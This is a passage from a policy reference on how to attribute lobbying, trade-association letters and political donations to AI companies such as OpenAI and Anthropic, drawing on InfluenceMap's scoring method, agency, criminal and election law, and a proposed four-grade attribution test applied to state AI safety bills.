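A few companies make the most powerful AI models, so under this theory they should do much of their lobbying themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic do. The theory fits less well when a safety law would place the same duty on every large developer, because the companies then share an interest and can pursue it cheaply through an association. Bombardini and Trebbi studied trade policy, where companies mostly ask for favours, and did not examine whether companies use associations to avoid blame.

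Charles Cho and colleagues (2018) came closer to that question by comparing the sustainability reports of large American oil and gas companies with the same companies' political activity over a bill to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling. They found that the reports differed sharply from the lobbying. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks companies' climate lobbying, cites their study as a reason not to rely on what companies choose to report.

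Some of the best evidence of hidden influence comes from Bertrand et al. (2021), who studied charities and public comments on proposed federal regulations. After a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' did. The company may have asked for help or funded people who already agreed with it. Either way, a regulator who didn't know about the grant would have treated the nonprofit's comments as independent of the company.

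In European climate policy, companies have moved faster than their industry associations. The share of companies lobbying at least partly in line with the Paris Agreement rose from one in four in 2019 to half by 2025, while associations lagged behind, according to e-mc2.gr's *European firms ramping up lobbying for climate action, report finds*. Some of those companies may have left unpopular lobbying to their associations, but associations could also lag because they wait for their slowest members. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

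### How InfluenceMap scores a company's associations

InfluenceMap has faced this problem with hundreds of companies, and its method gives trade association membership limited weight rather than ignoring it or treating it as full agreement. *LobbyMap Methodology* describes the current version.

Researchers first assess the company's own conduct, using public evidence such as chief executives' statements, replies to government consultations and reliable press reports. They score each item from +2, for strong support of a climate policy, to −2, for opposition. Support with conditions that would seriously weaken the policy scores −1. Replies to consultations and statements by top managers count most, and detailed policy positions count more than general statements. Researchers exclude evidence more than five years old. The weighted result is the company's organisation score, from 0 to 100.

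InfluenceMap then scores each association in the same way and rates the company's link to it from 1 to 10. A board seat strengthens the link, and so does a small membership, because each member then matters more. In an example from an older account of the method, executive committee members get an 8 and ordinary members a 3. The link weakens if the company has clearly and publicly disagreed with the association's position on climate change. InfluenceMap also rates each association's influence.

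The older account includes a worked example whose result matches a weighted average:

relationship score = Σ(O × S × R) ÷ Σ(S × R)

O is an association's own score, S the strength of the company's link to it, and R the association's influence. In the example, a company belongs to six associations with scores from 10 to 90 percent. The top of the fraction comes to 103.3 and the bottom to 213, which gives 48 percent. A second formula combines this with the company's own conduct:

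overall score = organisation score × (1 − W) + relationship score × W

W is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the associations count. It depends partly on how many links the researchers have found, so that one or two memberships don't distort the result.

The method might apply to SB 53 as follows. Suppose W is 0.2, scores from −2 to +2 convert to a scale of 0 to 100 points, and TechNet and the Business Software Alliance are equally influential. These settings are invented, and a real score would rest on far more than one bill. Anthropic's support earns 100 points. TechNet's "oppose unless amended" probably earns −1, or 25 points. Anthropic's overall score is then 85.

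OpenAI is an ordinary member of both associations, so its relationship score is the average of 25 and 0, or 12.5. Its own score depends on how a researcher reads Lehane's letter. If the letter is neutral, OpenAI gets 50 for its own conduct and 42.5 overall. If the letter counts as support with conditions that would gut the bill, OpenAI gets 25 for its own conduct and 22.5 overall. The choice between these readings changes the overall score by 20 points, while the two memberships lower it by at most 7.5. That seems about right, since a company's own words should count for more than a letter that 39 other companies also paid for.

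Most of this would work for AI. Researchers could score letters on state bills, and Google's seat on TechNet's executive council would give it a stronger link to the group than OpenAI has. Choosing a benchmark would be harder. InfluenceMap measures companies against the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, or government proposals for meeting the Paris Agreement. AI policy has no body of comparable standing, and governments disagree. The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws, so a company could score well against the administration's proposals and badly against California's.

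Newsom convened an expert group after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 was meant to put the group's June 2025 report into practice. A researcher could use that report as a benchmark, but TechNet and its partners quoted it against SB 53 because the experts had cautioned against rules based on a developer's size. Since even a good benchmark would sometimes favour a bill's opponents, it may be safer to score a company's position on each provision, such as audits or incident reporting, than to give the company one grade for "AI safety".

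### Dissent, exit and silence

Apple left the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2009 because the Chamber opposed federal limits on greenhouse gases. Several electricity companies had left over the same issue in the weeks before. Nike gave up its seat on the Chamber's board but remained a member. After Apple left, nobody could reasonably attribute the Chamber's climate position to it. Nike had made its disagreement clear too, but its dues still helped pay for the lobbying.

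A company that leaves a trade association over AI may lose good representation on tax, trade and immigration, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to leave over every letter it disagrees with. It can instead state its own position, as Anthropic did on SB 53. Legislators could then see Anthropic's support and TechNet's objections separately in the same document. Anthropic's letter, as the committee quoted it, made the company's position clear but did not mention TechNet, so it was a milder form of dissent than Nike's.

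OpenAI's general disclaimer that no outside group speaks for it is less informative than a specific objection, because it doesn't identify which of its associations' positions OpenAI rejects. It is also easy to make. OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of its views. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 as part of what it called an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", Fortune reported. The Business Software Alliance's 2025 letter is therefore no longer a fair guide to OpenAI's view of the law, whatever OpenAI thought of the letter at the time.

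A member company's silence about its association's position is harder to interpret. Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, is also a member of the Business Software Alliance, but its silence on SB 53 is very weak evidence of its views because the bill didn't regulate it. Google's silence is stronger evidence because it develops the kind of model the bill covers, employs people to follow such legislation, and has an executive on TechNet's council. It must have known what TechNet was saying and could have corrected it with one letter. It is fair to conclude that Google could tolerate TechNet's position, but not that it wanted the bill to fail, since it may have been divided or indifferent.

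Undisclosed memberships deserve more suspicion. In its guidance for investors, the UN-supported Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) treats missing information about association memberships and funding as a warning sign of misaligned climate lobbying. A company can't claim to disagree openly with an association if it won't disclose that it funds it. The Business Software Alliance does list its members on its letters, but not how much each pays.

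### Gifts to the attorneys general

AI companies have also given treasury money to two party groups that help elect state attorneys general, the officials who enforce SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Moore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*, found the gifts in filings with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. He counted more than $2 million from technology companies between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026, including these amounts:

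| Company | Democratic group | Republican group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | $250,000 |
| Google | $300,000 | At least $250,000 |
| Meta | $205,000 | $200,000 |
| Microsoft | $52,500 | None reported |
| xAI | $25,000 | None reported |

The companies gave this money themselves, so attribution is simple, but their aims are less clear. Google and Meta gave the two parties equal amounts in the spring of 2026, apparently to stay on good terms with whoever holds office. xAI gave to the Democratic group while it was suing Rob Bonta of California, one of the party's best-known attorneys general, over a law on training data. Such gifts provide almost no evidence of a company's view of any particular law.

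OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, both Democrats, to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. It made its first gift to the Democratic group, $75,000, in April 2025, and the approvals came that October, after Bonta had pressed for changes. But OpenAI gave the Republican group the same amount in May 2025, and the gifts have not prevented legal action by attorneys general of either party. In June 2026, a coalition led by New York's Democratic attorney general subpoenaed the company, and Florida's Republican attorney general sued it.

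OpenAI made all of its gifts before its June statement but did not mention them in it. It denied giving to super PACs, candidates and campaigns, and the attorney-general groups are none of these. It also wrote that, unlike many technology companies, it had not funded existing PACs "to shape the public narrative around AI", wording that does not cover a gift to a party group with wider aims. As far as the filings show, the denials are literally true, but a reader would be unlikely to guess from them that OpenAI had given $275,000 of its own money to groups that work to win elections. The omission matters more for OpenAI's candour than for its influence, because the sum is about 1 percent of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future.

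The denials also don't cover coalitions that pay for access. Sludge, the news site that published Moore's findings, reports that the Innovative Future Collective, whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, has paid for congressional staff to travel to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London.

Anthropic has stressed that Public First Action may not use the $40 million it gave in any election, including state ones. Moore reports no such condition on Anthropic's $250,000 gift to the Republican attorneys general, and one would make little sense for a group that exists to elect people. Anthropic never said the restriction applied to all its political money, and the ban on gifts from federal contractors covers only federal elections. Still, some of its treasury money has gone into electoral politics, and trackers that rely on FEC records would miss it because these groups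 report to the IRS.

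## Criteria for treating political spending as the company's own

When a company pays a political group from its treasury, the company has clearly acted. The disputes are mostly about people who gave their own money and groups that spoke for many companies at once. Lawyers have long dealt with similar disputes, because companies and governments can act only through people. The legal rules have other purposes, such as deciding who owes damages or which state broke a treaty, so none of them settles whether Greg Brockman's gifts were OpenAI's. But they show which facts have mattered in high-stakes cases.

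### Agency law

Agency law covers people who act for someone else, called the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, lists several ways one person's act can bind another.

An agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to him, that the principal wants him to act as he does. Brockman would have had it if OpenAI's board or chief executive had let him know that the company wanted money to go to Leading the Future, but nobody has reported such a message. His own guess that OpenAI would benefit would not be enough.

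Someone has apparent authority when outsiders reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that the person may act for the principal. Nathan Leamer, who runs a nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, wrote that OpenAI was one of his funders. That would matter only if OpenAI itself had given him reason to think so. A principal's silence can sometimes be a reason. In *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*, a Texas court quoted the Restatement's comment that silence may count when "a reasonable person would express dissent". Apparent authority ends once the belief stops being reasonable, so OpenAI's June statement probably ended any apparent authority the Brockmans had.

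Under estoppel, a person who never appointed an agent can still be liable for a deal if he knew that others thought it was his, knew that they might act on that belief to their detriment, and took no reasonable steps to correct them. By analogy, this rule fits Anthropic's two months of silence about the ban on using its gift in elections at least as well as it fits anything OpenAI did.

Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope includes assigned work and conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Brockman has tied his giving to OpenAI's mission, so a critic could say that he meant to serve the company. But OpenAI doesn't control how he spends his fortune, and no one has shown that it assigned him the task. Chris Lehane,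 OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave advice when Leading the Future was starting. His advice is closer to falling within the scope of his employment, because OpenAI pays him to influence AI policy.

A principal can also adopt an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The American Law Institute defines it as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", and it gives the act the same effect as if the principal had authorised it. The law professor Deborah DeMott writes in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and consent to something specific. She describes a client whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a state bar fund, and the insurer argued that by doing so he had approved the settlement. A Colorado court refused to assume this without more facts.

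Keeping a benefit can be evidence of consent, but it is poor evidence here because OpenAI can't give the benefit back if Brockman's gifts make Congress friendlier to AI companies. California's standard jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, allows a court to infer approval from conduct that makes sense only as approval. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, an instruction for federal juries, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision".

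In a case about an unlawful marketing text, the Ninth Circuit held that companies could not ratify the act of a sender who was not their agent. The Brockmans said they gave on their own behalf, which leaves OpenAI little to ratify in the legal sense. OpenAI could still adopt the gifts politically, for instance by taking credit for them, but it would then be hard for it to disown the advertisements. According to DeMott, most legal systems don't let a principal accept a deal with an outsider while rejecting the methods that produced it.

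### Corporate criminal law

English courts traditionally convicted a company of most crimes only if the guilty person was its "directing mind and will". In the leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass*, a Tesco shop advertised cheap washing powder when it had only full-price packs left. The store manager was responsible for checking the display, but the House of Lords held that his failure to do so was not Tesco's. Lord Reid reasoned that the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers normally "speak and act as the company", and that subordinates do so only if the board has given them full discretion over part of its work.

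Rank is no longer enough to make an executive's acts the company's own, though it would make Brockman a plausible candidate. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability Options Paper* (2026) describes how prosecutors lost a case against Barclays. They accused the bank of fraud committed through its chief executive, its finance chief and three others while it was raising capital in 2008, and argued that these people had authority to negotiate with the investors. The judge required authority to decide on the transactions as a whole, which the board had kept, so in 2018 he dismissed the charges against the bank. (The four individuals who stood trial were later acquitted.) Under this rule, a gift by Dario Amodei would be Anthropic's only if he had the power to make that gift for the company and was using that power.

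The Privy Council's decision in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995) points towards a more flexible approach. Meridian's chief investment officer used funds the company managed to buy a large stake in a New Zealand business, without the knowledge of the board or managing director. Meridian did not disclose the stake, as the law required of large shareholders. The Privy Council held that Meridian knew what its investment officer knew, whether or not he was its directing mind, because the purpose of the disclosure law required it. Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only rules about whose acts count as the company's.

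His point is useful for political money, because a legislator who wants to know where OpenAI stands needs a different rule from a court deciding on a fine. But the facts of *Meridian* don't support attributing the Brockmans' gifts to OpenAI, because the investment officer traded with his employer's authority and other people's money, while the Brockmans spent their own.

Parliament has since made it easier to convict companies. A 2023 provision, *Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*, made an organisation guilty of listed economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority". On June 29, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced it with the same rule for all offences. The law firm Travers Smith considers the change significant for every business with a connection to the UK.

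A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation, or in actually running it. Brockman, who runs OpenAI's infrastructure programme, would almost certainly qualify. Political giving is lawful, so the rule applies only by analogy, and even then the gift probably falls outside it because he needed no authority from OpenAI to donate his own money. Lehane's advice would again be harder to decide.

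### State responsibility

Governments face this problem when soldiers, officials or militias do something the state would rather disown. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted articles on when such acts count as the state's own.

Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of all its organs, however junior. An official acting in a private capacity counts as a private person, according to a United Nations record of an earlier debate in the commission. But under Article 7, the conduct of an official acting in an official capacity is the state's even if he ignores his instructions. So Brockman's cheque would not be OpenAI's if he truly wrote it in a private capacity. If Lehane advised Leading the Future as OpenAI's head of global affairs, the advice would be OpenAI's even if nobody had asked him to give it.

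Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied this test strictly to the contras, rebels whom the United States supported against Nicaragua's government. It held the United States responsible for its own support, but attributed the contras' acts to it only where it had taken part in them or directed them. The contras' general dependence on American help was not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control", but this still required the state to help plan and supervise a force's operations, as well as paying for and equipping it.

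On either standard, a donor who only pays is not responsible for everything a super PAC does. Meta probably would be responsible for everything its own committees do, because it set them up, funded them and explained what they were for. Their separate names wouldn't relieve it of responsibility either, since according to the commission's commentary, in a United Nations edition, a state can't escape responsibility by dividing itself into separate legal bodies.

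Article 11, the counterpart of ratification, applies if a state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini reportedly telephoned to congratulate them. Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) explains that, in the ICJ's view, such approval did not make the attack Iran's own act. Similarly, if Sam Altman had praised Brockman's gift, that would not have made it OpenAI's.

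The commentary explains that the line is drawn so narrowly to respect "the autonomy of persons acting on their own account". It adds that a government is not responsible for a mob's attack on an embassy itself, but is responsible if it fails to protect the building. Likewise, a company can deserve blame for leaving a false impression uncorrected even when the gift that caused it was private.

### Election law

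The FEC counts someone as an agent of a campaign or party only if they have actual authority, express or implied, to do certain things, such as request an advertisement (FindLaw reproduces the definition). An earlier definition, quoted in a 2006 FEC notice, also included people whose position in a campaign made it reasonably appear that they had authority. The FEC dropped that part after Congress rewrote the campaign finance laws in 2002, and in 2004 a court ordered it to explain why.

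In its *Revised E&J for agent* (2006), the FEC argued that apparent authority exists to protect people who lose money by relying on someone's false claim to represent another. It said that nobody suffers that kind of loss in an election, and that a rule based on appearances could restrict lawful political activity. This is a good argument against penalising a company because its president appears to speak for it, but it is weaker when the public is only trying to describe who is behind a campaign.

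The FEC also treats an advertisement as coordinated if someone other than the campaign pays for it, it has certain content, and the payer has dealt with the campaign in one of several listed ways, such as acting at its request. But that rule, set out in the eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, concerns dealings with candidates, parties and their agents. OpenAI is none of these, so the rule doesn't apply to its relationship with Leading the Future, and the FEC attributes the Brockmans' gifts to the Brockmans themselves.

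### A graded test

The following test is this reference's own proposal, and no court or agency uses it. It uses the factors that recur in the legal rules: who paid, who decided, what the person's job was, and whether the organisation adopted the act. The law mostly gives yes-or-no answers because a case has to be decided for one side. A description of political spending can be more precise, so the test has four grades.

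| Grade | When it applies | A fair description |
|---|---|---|
| Company act | The company paid, directed the gift, chose the recipient or knowingly adopted the gift as its own | "The company gave" |
| Company-backed | The company helped to arrange someone else's gift; or a senior leader gave to an effort that the company had itself substantially supported; or a group took a position while using the company's money and name | "The company supports the effort" |
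| Leadership-linked | A senior leader gave his own money to a recipient whose purpose matches the company's regulatory interests, or explained the gift by the company's mission | "The company's president gave" |
| Personal | Anything else that an employee, executive or owner gives | "A private citizen gave" |

Eight factors decide the grade, and they don't carry equal weight.

| Factor | Effect on the grade |
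|---|---|
| Source of funds | Treasury money is enough for a company act |
| Authorisation | Enough for a company act if someone with the power to decide for the company directed the gift or chose the recipient |
| Company staff or resources | Enough for company-backed if they arranged the gift; if they helped the recipient, the donor must also be a senior leader |
| The giver's rank and control | Never enough alone, but leadership-linked requires a senior leader |
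| Match between the recipient's purpose and the company's regulatory interests | Creates a presumption of leadership-linked when the giver is a senior leader |
| A break from past giving | Only adds weight |
| Say over the recipient | Enough for company-backed if the company uses it; close direction makes the recipient's own acts the company's too |
| The company's response | Knowing adoption is enough for a company act; a denial has to be specific to lower a grade |

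Political spending from a company's treasury is presumed to be the company's own. The company can rebut that presumption only by showing that someone spent the money without permission and that it tried to get the money back. The presumption is weaker for spending linked to the company's leadership. A donor can rebut it by showing that he backed the same cause before he joined the company, or that he also funds policies that would hurt the company.

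Staff help to political groups needs its own rule, because both the company and its critics can abuse it. If an employee advises a political group on the subject he handles at work, he is presumed under the test to have done so as part of his job. The company knows when he gave the advice and who approved it, so it is reasonable to expect the company to supply those details. But the critic has to show that the help was substantial, meaning it shaped who ran the group, what the group did or who paid for it. Without that requirement, a single phone call could be enough to attribute a friend's donation to the company.

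The grade applies to one act at a time. If a company gives to a nonprofit, the gift is the company's own act, but the advertisements that the nonprofit later pays for count as the company's only if the company directs or takes part in them. The contras case is a good guide to this distinction.

### The test applied

| Spending | Deciding facts | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Brockmans' $25 million to Leading the Future | The president's and his wife's own money; a close match of purpose; a sharp break from past giving; the extent of Lehane's help is unknown | Leadership-linked for OpenAI |
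| The Brockmans' $25 million to MAGA Inc. | Their own money; the recipient has many purposes, but Brockman explained his giving by AI and OpenAI's mission | Leadership-linked for OpenAI, weakly |
| Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action | Treasury money, which the company announced | Company act |
| AnthroPAC's gifts to candidates | Employees' money, but a committee under the company's control picks the recipients | Company act |
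| Amodei's $1 million to the Public First super PAC | The chief executive's own money; the company funds the same network | Company-backed |
| Meta's committees | Treasury money; Meta founded the committees and stated their purpose | Company act, including their advertising |
| Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million to Leading the Future | The money came through the firm's own company | Company act for the firm; no grade for OpenAI |
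| The Business Software Alliance's 2025 letter against California's SB 53 | OpenAI paid dues, the letter listed it as a member, and it did not object | Company-backed for OpenAI, weakly |

AnthroPAC shows why the source of funds can't be the only test. The alliance's letter about SB 53 ranks low within its grade because OpenAI was one of 40 members and nobody has shown that it helped write the letter. OpenAI later supported mandatory outside audits, so it can't be presumed to still agree with the alliance about them.

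**The Brockmans and Leading the Future.** The case for a higher grade rests mainly on Lehane's advice when Leading the Future was starting. Because AI policy is his job, he is presumed under the test to have been working for OpenAI, and the company has given no details that would rebut this. The remaining question is whether his help was substantial. Lehane has played down his help and says he wants the network to be "their own independent outside thing", according to Transformer.

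Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, reportedly picked Josh Vlasto to help run the group. Vlasto's role is large. The journalist Taylor Lorenz found that an agency paying influencers to spread anti-China messages for the network said it reported directly to him. If Lehane did choose Vlasto, he helped decide who would run the campaign, and the gift would count as company-backed. For now the claim is unconfirmed hearsay, which isn't enough to change the grade.

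Leamer's texts don't change the grade of the Brockmans' gift either, since OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company paid anything. A bank record showing a payment from OpenAI, or an email from someone at OpenAI giving the group instructions, would settle the point. A payment from OpenAI would be a company act, however the Brockmans' gift is graded.

**Amodei and Public First.** The grade measures how closely a gift is tied to the company, not how much it matters, so Amodei's $1 million gets a higher grade than the $25 million given to Leading the Future. Before Amodei gave, Anthropic had put $20 million into the nonprofit that runs the super PAC he chose. Anthropic's second $20 million came later, so it doesn't count here. OpenAI denies having given Leading the Future anything.

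Anthropic's gift to Public First Action should not get a lower grade. The best argument for one is that Anthropic barred its money from elections, so the gift supported public education and not the super PAC. The ban matters, and it is why Amodei's gift isn't a company act. But the nonprofit and its super PACs have the same founders and largely the same aims, and the nonprofit appears to have supplied much of the super PACs' money. A large gift to one part of such a network helps the rest, if only by freeing other donors' money for elections. Leadership-linked would be the better grade if Public First Action published accounts showing that no money had moved in this way.

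An engineer's donation to the same super PAC counts as personal, because an engineer does not run Anthropic. It would count as the company's own if someone who handles politics for the company had asked the engineer to give.

### Objections

**Employees' political freedom.** People may reasonably worry that a test like this makes private citizens answer to their employers for their politics. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has limited employers' power over their staff's politics since 1937. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code, quoted in Justia's *2009 California Labor Code* (2009), bars any employer rule "forbidding or preventing employees from engaging or participating in politics" or "controlling or directing, or tending to control or direct" their political activities. Section 1102 forbids employers to threaten employees with dismissal to make them follow,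 or not follow, a political line. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1101* confirms that section 1101 was still in force at the end of 2025.

Under these sections, a company that ordered its staff not to support Leading the Future would probably break the law, so its failure to stop them is not evidence that it approves. The same may apply to Brockman, although a dispute over a company's own president would be unusual. If a company pressed employees to donate to a group, it would also risk breaking the law, and their donations would count as the company's own.

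The protection has limits, since an employer may discipline an employee whose politics significantly disrupt its business or the employee's own duties, according to Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester*. The employment law firm Littler describes the two sections as protection against political discrimination, and neither appears to stop a company from publicly disagreeing with an executive, refusing to lend its staff to a super PAC, or deciding what its head of global affairs does during working hours. It is less clear whether OpenAI could forbid Lehane to advise such a group in his free time. Legal Aid at Work's *Your Right as an Employee to Engage in Political Activity* cautions that the law is still evolving.

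Under the test, ordinary employees' gifts are personal unless the company helped to arrange them, no matter how many employees give. Senior leaders get less protection. If they spend their own money on their company's regulatory fights, their gifts can receive the lowest grade, but that grade only identifies their role. Calling Brockman "OpenAI's president" when reporting his gift doesn't restrict what he may do with his money.

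A company could benefit from an executive's gift and then publish a paragraph disowning it. For that reason, a company's denial can't change the grade given to spending from its treasury, and a general denial like OpenAI's counts for little even when the gift is private. A useful denial names the position the company rejects, comes soon after the act, and has some consequence, such as ending staff contact with the group.

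Silence is harder to judge, and legal rules on it differ. In Germany, the other party to an unauthorised contract can demand to know whether the principal approves, and two weeks without a reply count as a refusal. DeMott notes that an earlier version of the Principles of European Contract Law treated such silence as approval, and that a later version reversed this. The German rule seems safer for political gifts, since companies ignore journalists for many reasons. A company that doesn't answer has not adopted the gift, but it has also supplied no facts to rebut a presumption against the company.

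**Hindsight.** The test uses the facts as they stood on the day of the gift, just as actual authority depends on what an agent believed when he acted. People who know how a campaign turned out tend to see a plan behind it. Leading the Future moved towards OpenAI's positions on state laws in 2026, which can make the Brockmans' gifts look like part of a company strategy from the start. But they gave in September 2025, when the group was campaigning against the kind of state laws that OpenAI later endorsed. Evidence that comes out later still counts if it concerns the day of the gift. A 2025 email between Lehane and Vlasto would therefore count even if it surfaced years afterwards, but a change of policy in 2026 would not.

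Companies can exploit hindsight too. DeMott compares the power to ratify with an option, because the principal can wait to see whether a deal turns out well before accepting it. A company could similarly wait for the election result before deciding whether to embrace an executive's super PAC or call it a private matter. If a company does claim credit, the gift should keep the higher grade, even if the company later withdraws the claim.

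Bias can affect which evidence seems decisive. A critic of OpenAI will find Leamer's texts decisive, and an admirer of Anthropic will find the ban on election spending decisive. One check is to swap the names. If OpenAI had given $20 million to a nonprofit on condition that none of it went on elections, and Altman had then given $1 million to the nonprofit's super PAC, most of OpenAI's critics would say that the company was behind his gift, so they should be willing to say something similar about Amodei's. Anthropic's critics can imagine the reverse, in which its president had given $25 million to a super PAC and its policy chief had offered some advice at the launch.

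It would also help if two people graded each case separately, factor by factor, and published where they disagreed. They would most likely disagree over whether staff help was "substantial" and how closely a recipient's purpose has to match the company's interests. Neither factor has an obvious cutoff, and a stricter grader could reclassify the MAGA Inc. gift as personal.

Swapping names won't correct for missing evidence. Anthropic's gifts are easy to grade because the company announced them, while a company that gave secretly to a nonprofit would get no grade. Treating every gap as proof of secret giving would be worse, since a company that had given nothing could never disprove it. A published grade should instead include a date and a list of what remains undisclosed. Leading the Future's list would include the donors to Build American AI, and Public First Action's would include the terms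 of Anthropic's gifts.

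## Comparing safety commitments with political behaviour

Once researchers know who a donation or letter should be attributed to, they can compare it with the company's promises. Lyon, Delmas, Maxwell and colleagues argued for such comparisons in environmental policy in *CSR Needs CPR* (2018). (CSR is corporate social responsibility, and CPR is their term for corporate political responsibility.) They argued that a company's lobbying may affect the environment more than any change to its own operations, so a rating that covers only the operations can mislead badly. Cho and colleagues' findings about oil and gas companies fit that argument.

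*Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) found that the heaviest and lightest emitters of greenhouse gases both spent more on climate lobbying than the companies in between. The amount a company spends therefore doesn't show which side it is on, so researchers have to look at its positions on particular laws.

### Turning a promise into something checkable

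A promise to support "strong safety standards" is too general to check against a company's political record, because legislatures vote on specific bills. The first step is to rewrite the promise as a law that a legislature could pass. For AI, that might be a law requiring large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, report serious incidents and pay a penalty if they fail to do any of this. The rewriting is best done before looking at the company's record, to avoid the temptation to adjust the promise to fit.

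The next step is to list, with dates, what the company and its people did about such laws, and to give each act an attribution grade. A company act can decide the verdict alone. A company-backed act counts unless the company's own acts contradict it. A leadership-linked act can only strengthen a verdict based on other acts. Personal gifts don't count. The verdict on each policy is match, conflict or no evidence.

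A few rules keep the comparison fair. A company can't break a promise it hasn't yet made. Support before a vote counts for more than support after a bill becomes law, when the company has to comply anyway. A company that backs a bill without reservations backs all of it. A company that has promised only to behave safely can openly oppose safety laws without being inconsistent, though it may be wrong to oppose them.

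These are the positions of OpenAI and Anthropic on six measures:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Reportedly supported | Opposed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Proposed another way to comply; backed the law by June 2026 | Supported before the final votes |
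| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Backed the law by June 2026 | A co-founder criticised the bill; the company later supported state transparency laws |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Supported, then disowned its main provision | Opposed |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Supported before it passed | Supported before it passed |

### OpenAI's record

Most of these came before OpenAI's June 2026 statement, so they can't be judged against it. But the company had already asked for regulation in May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. That July, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would test their models before release.

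SB 1047 would have made much of that promise a legal duty for the largest developers and required outside audits. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of August 21, 2024, while stressing its support for federal regulation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would keep the United States ahead of China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, he also said the bill would only formalise safety evaluations that the labs had already publicly committed to. OpenAI's opposition therefore conflicts with its promise, unless it really wanted the same duties in federal law.

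OpenAI's later actions make it hard to believe that it opposed the state bill because it wanted federal rules. In March 2025 it proposed that developers who voluntarily let a federal body review their models should receive "liability protections including preemption from state based regulations" on the security of advanced models (Insurance Journal, 2025). The states would have lost their power over the subject, and the federal review replacing it would have been optional. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to a news report quoted in thezvi's blog post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Asked about having a federal agency set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it", though he allowed that it could help. Altman may have been objecting to government approval rather than testing,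 which OpenAI was already doing. Still, he was rejecting federal rules nine months after his company had opposed the state bill. The company's reported support for the moratorium is another reason for doubt.

The August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom is harder to judge. In it, Lehane proposed other ways to comply with California's rules, including the European Union's code of practice, which has substantial requirements, and a safety agreement with a federal agency, which might have very few. He was right that states can't carry out tests that need secret information or national security expertise, but SB 53 mainly required companies to publish their plans and report incidents, which a state can enforce without testing. Since he neither named nor opposed the bill in the letter, the fairest verdict is no evidence.

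In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported SB 3444 in Illinois. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did more than $1 billion of damage, as long as they had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quotes two law professors who thought the bill's requirements were very weak for so much protection. One of them, Gabriel Weil, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

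OpenAI backed away from the Illinois bill's liability shield within a month. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a Transformer report on written testimony to the Illinois Senate, in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said the company did not support the shield. She said it had backed the bill for other reasons and had been "silent" on that provision. This excuse is weak because the bill was known for the shield, and an OpenAI spokesperson had earlier told Wired that the company supported the bill's approach. The April position conflicts with any promise of public accountability, even if OpenAI corrected it quickly.

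OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315, in the same week as the testimony, is the best evidence in its favour. The bill requires outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans. The original RAISE Act had a similar requirement, but legislators removed it after industry opposition. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 while the bill's outcome was still uncertain, and it will have to pay for the audits.

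In its policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) also named SB 53 and the RAISE Act as models. Both were already law, so supporting them required little of the company. In the agenda, OpenAI asks Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, evaluate the most capable ones, but doesn't call for developers to need CAISI's approval before a release. Altman took the same position in Washington that month, asking for money for testing while resisting a mandatory licence, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. This was consistent with his company's 2026 promises, but he had abandoned the licensing he proposed in 2023.

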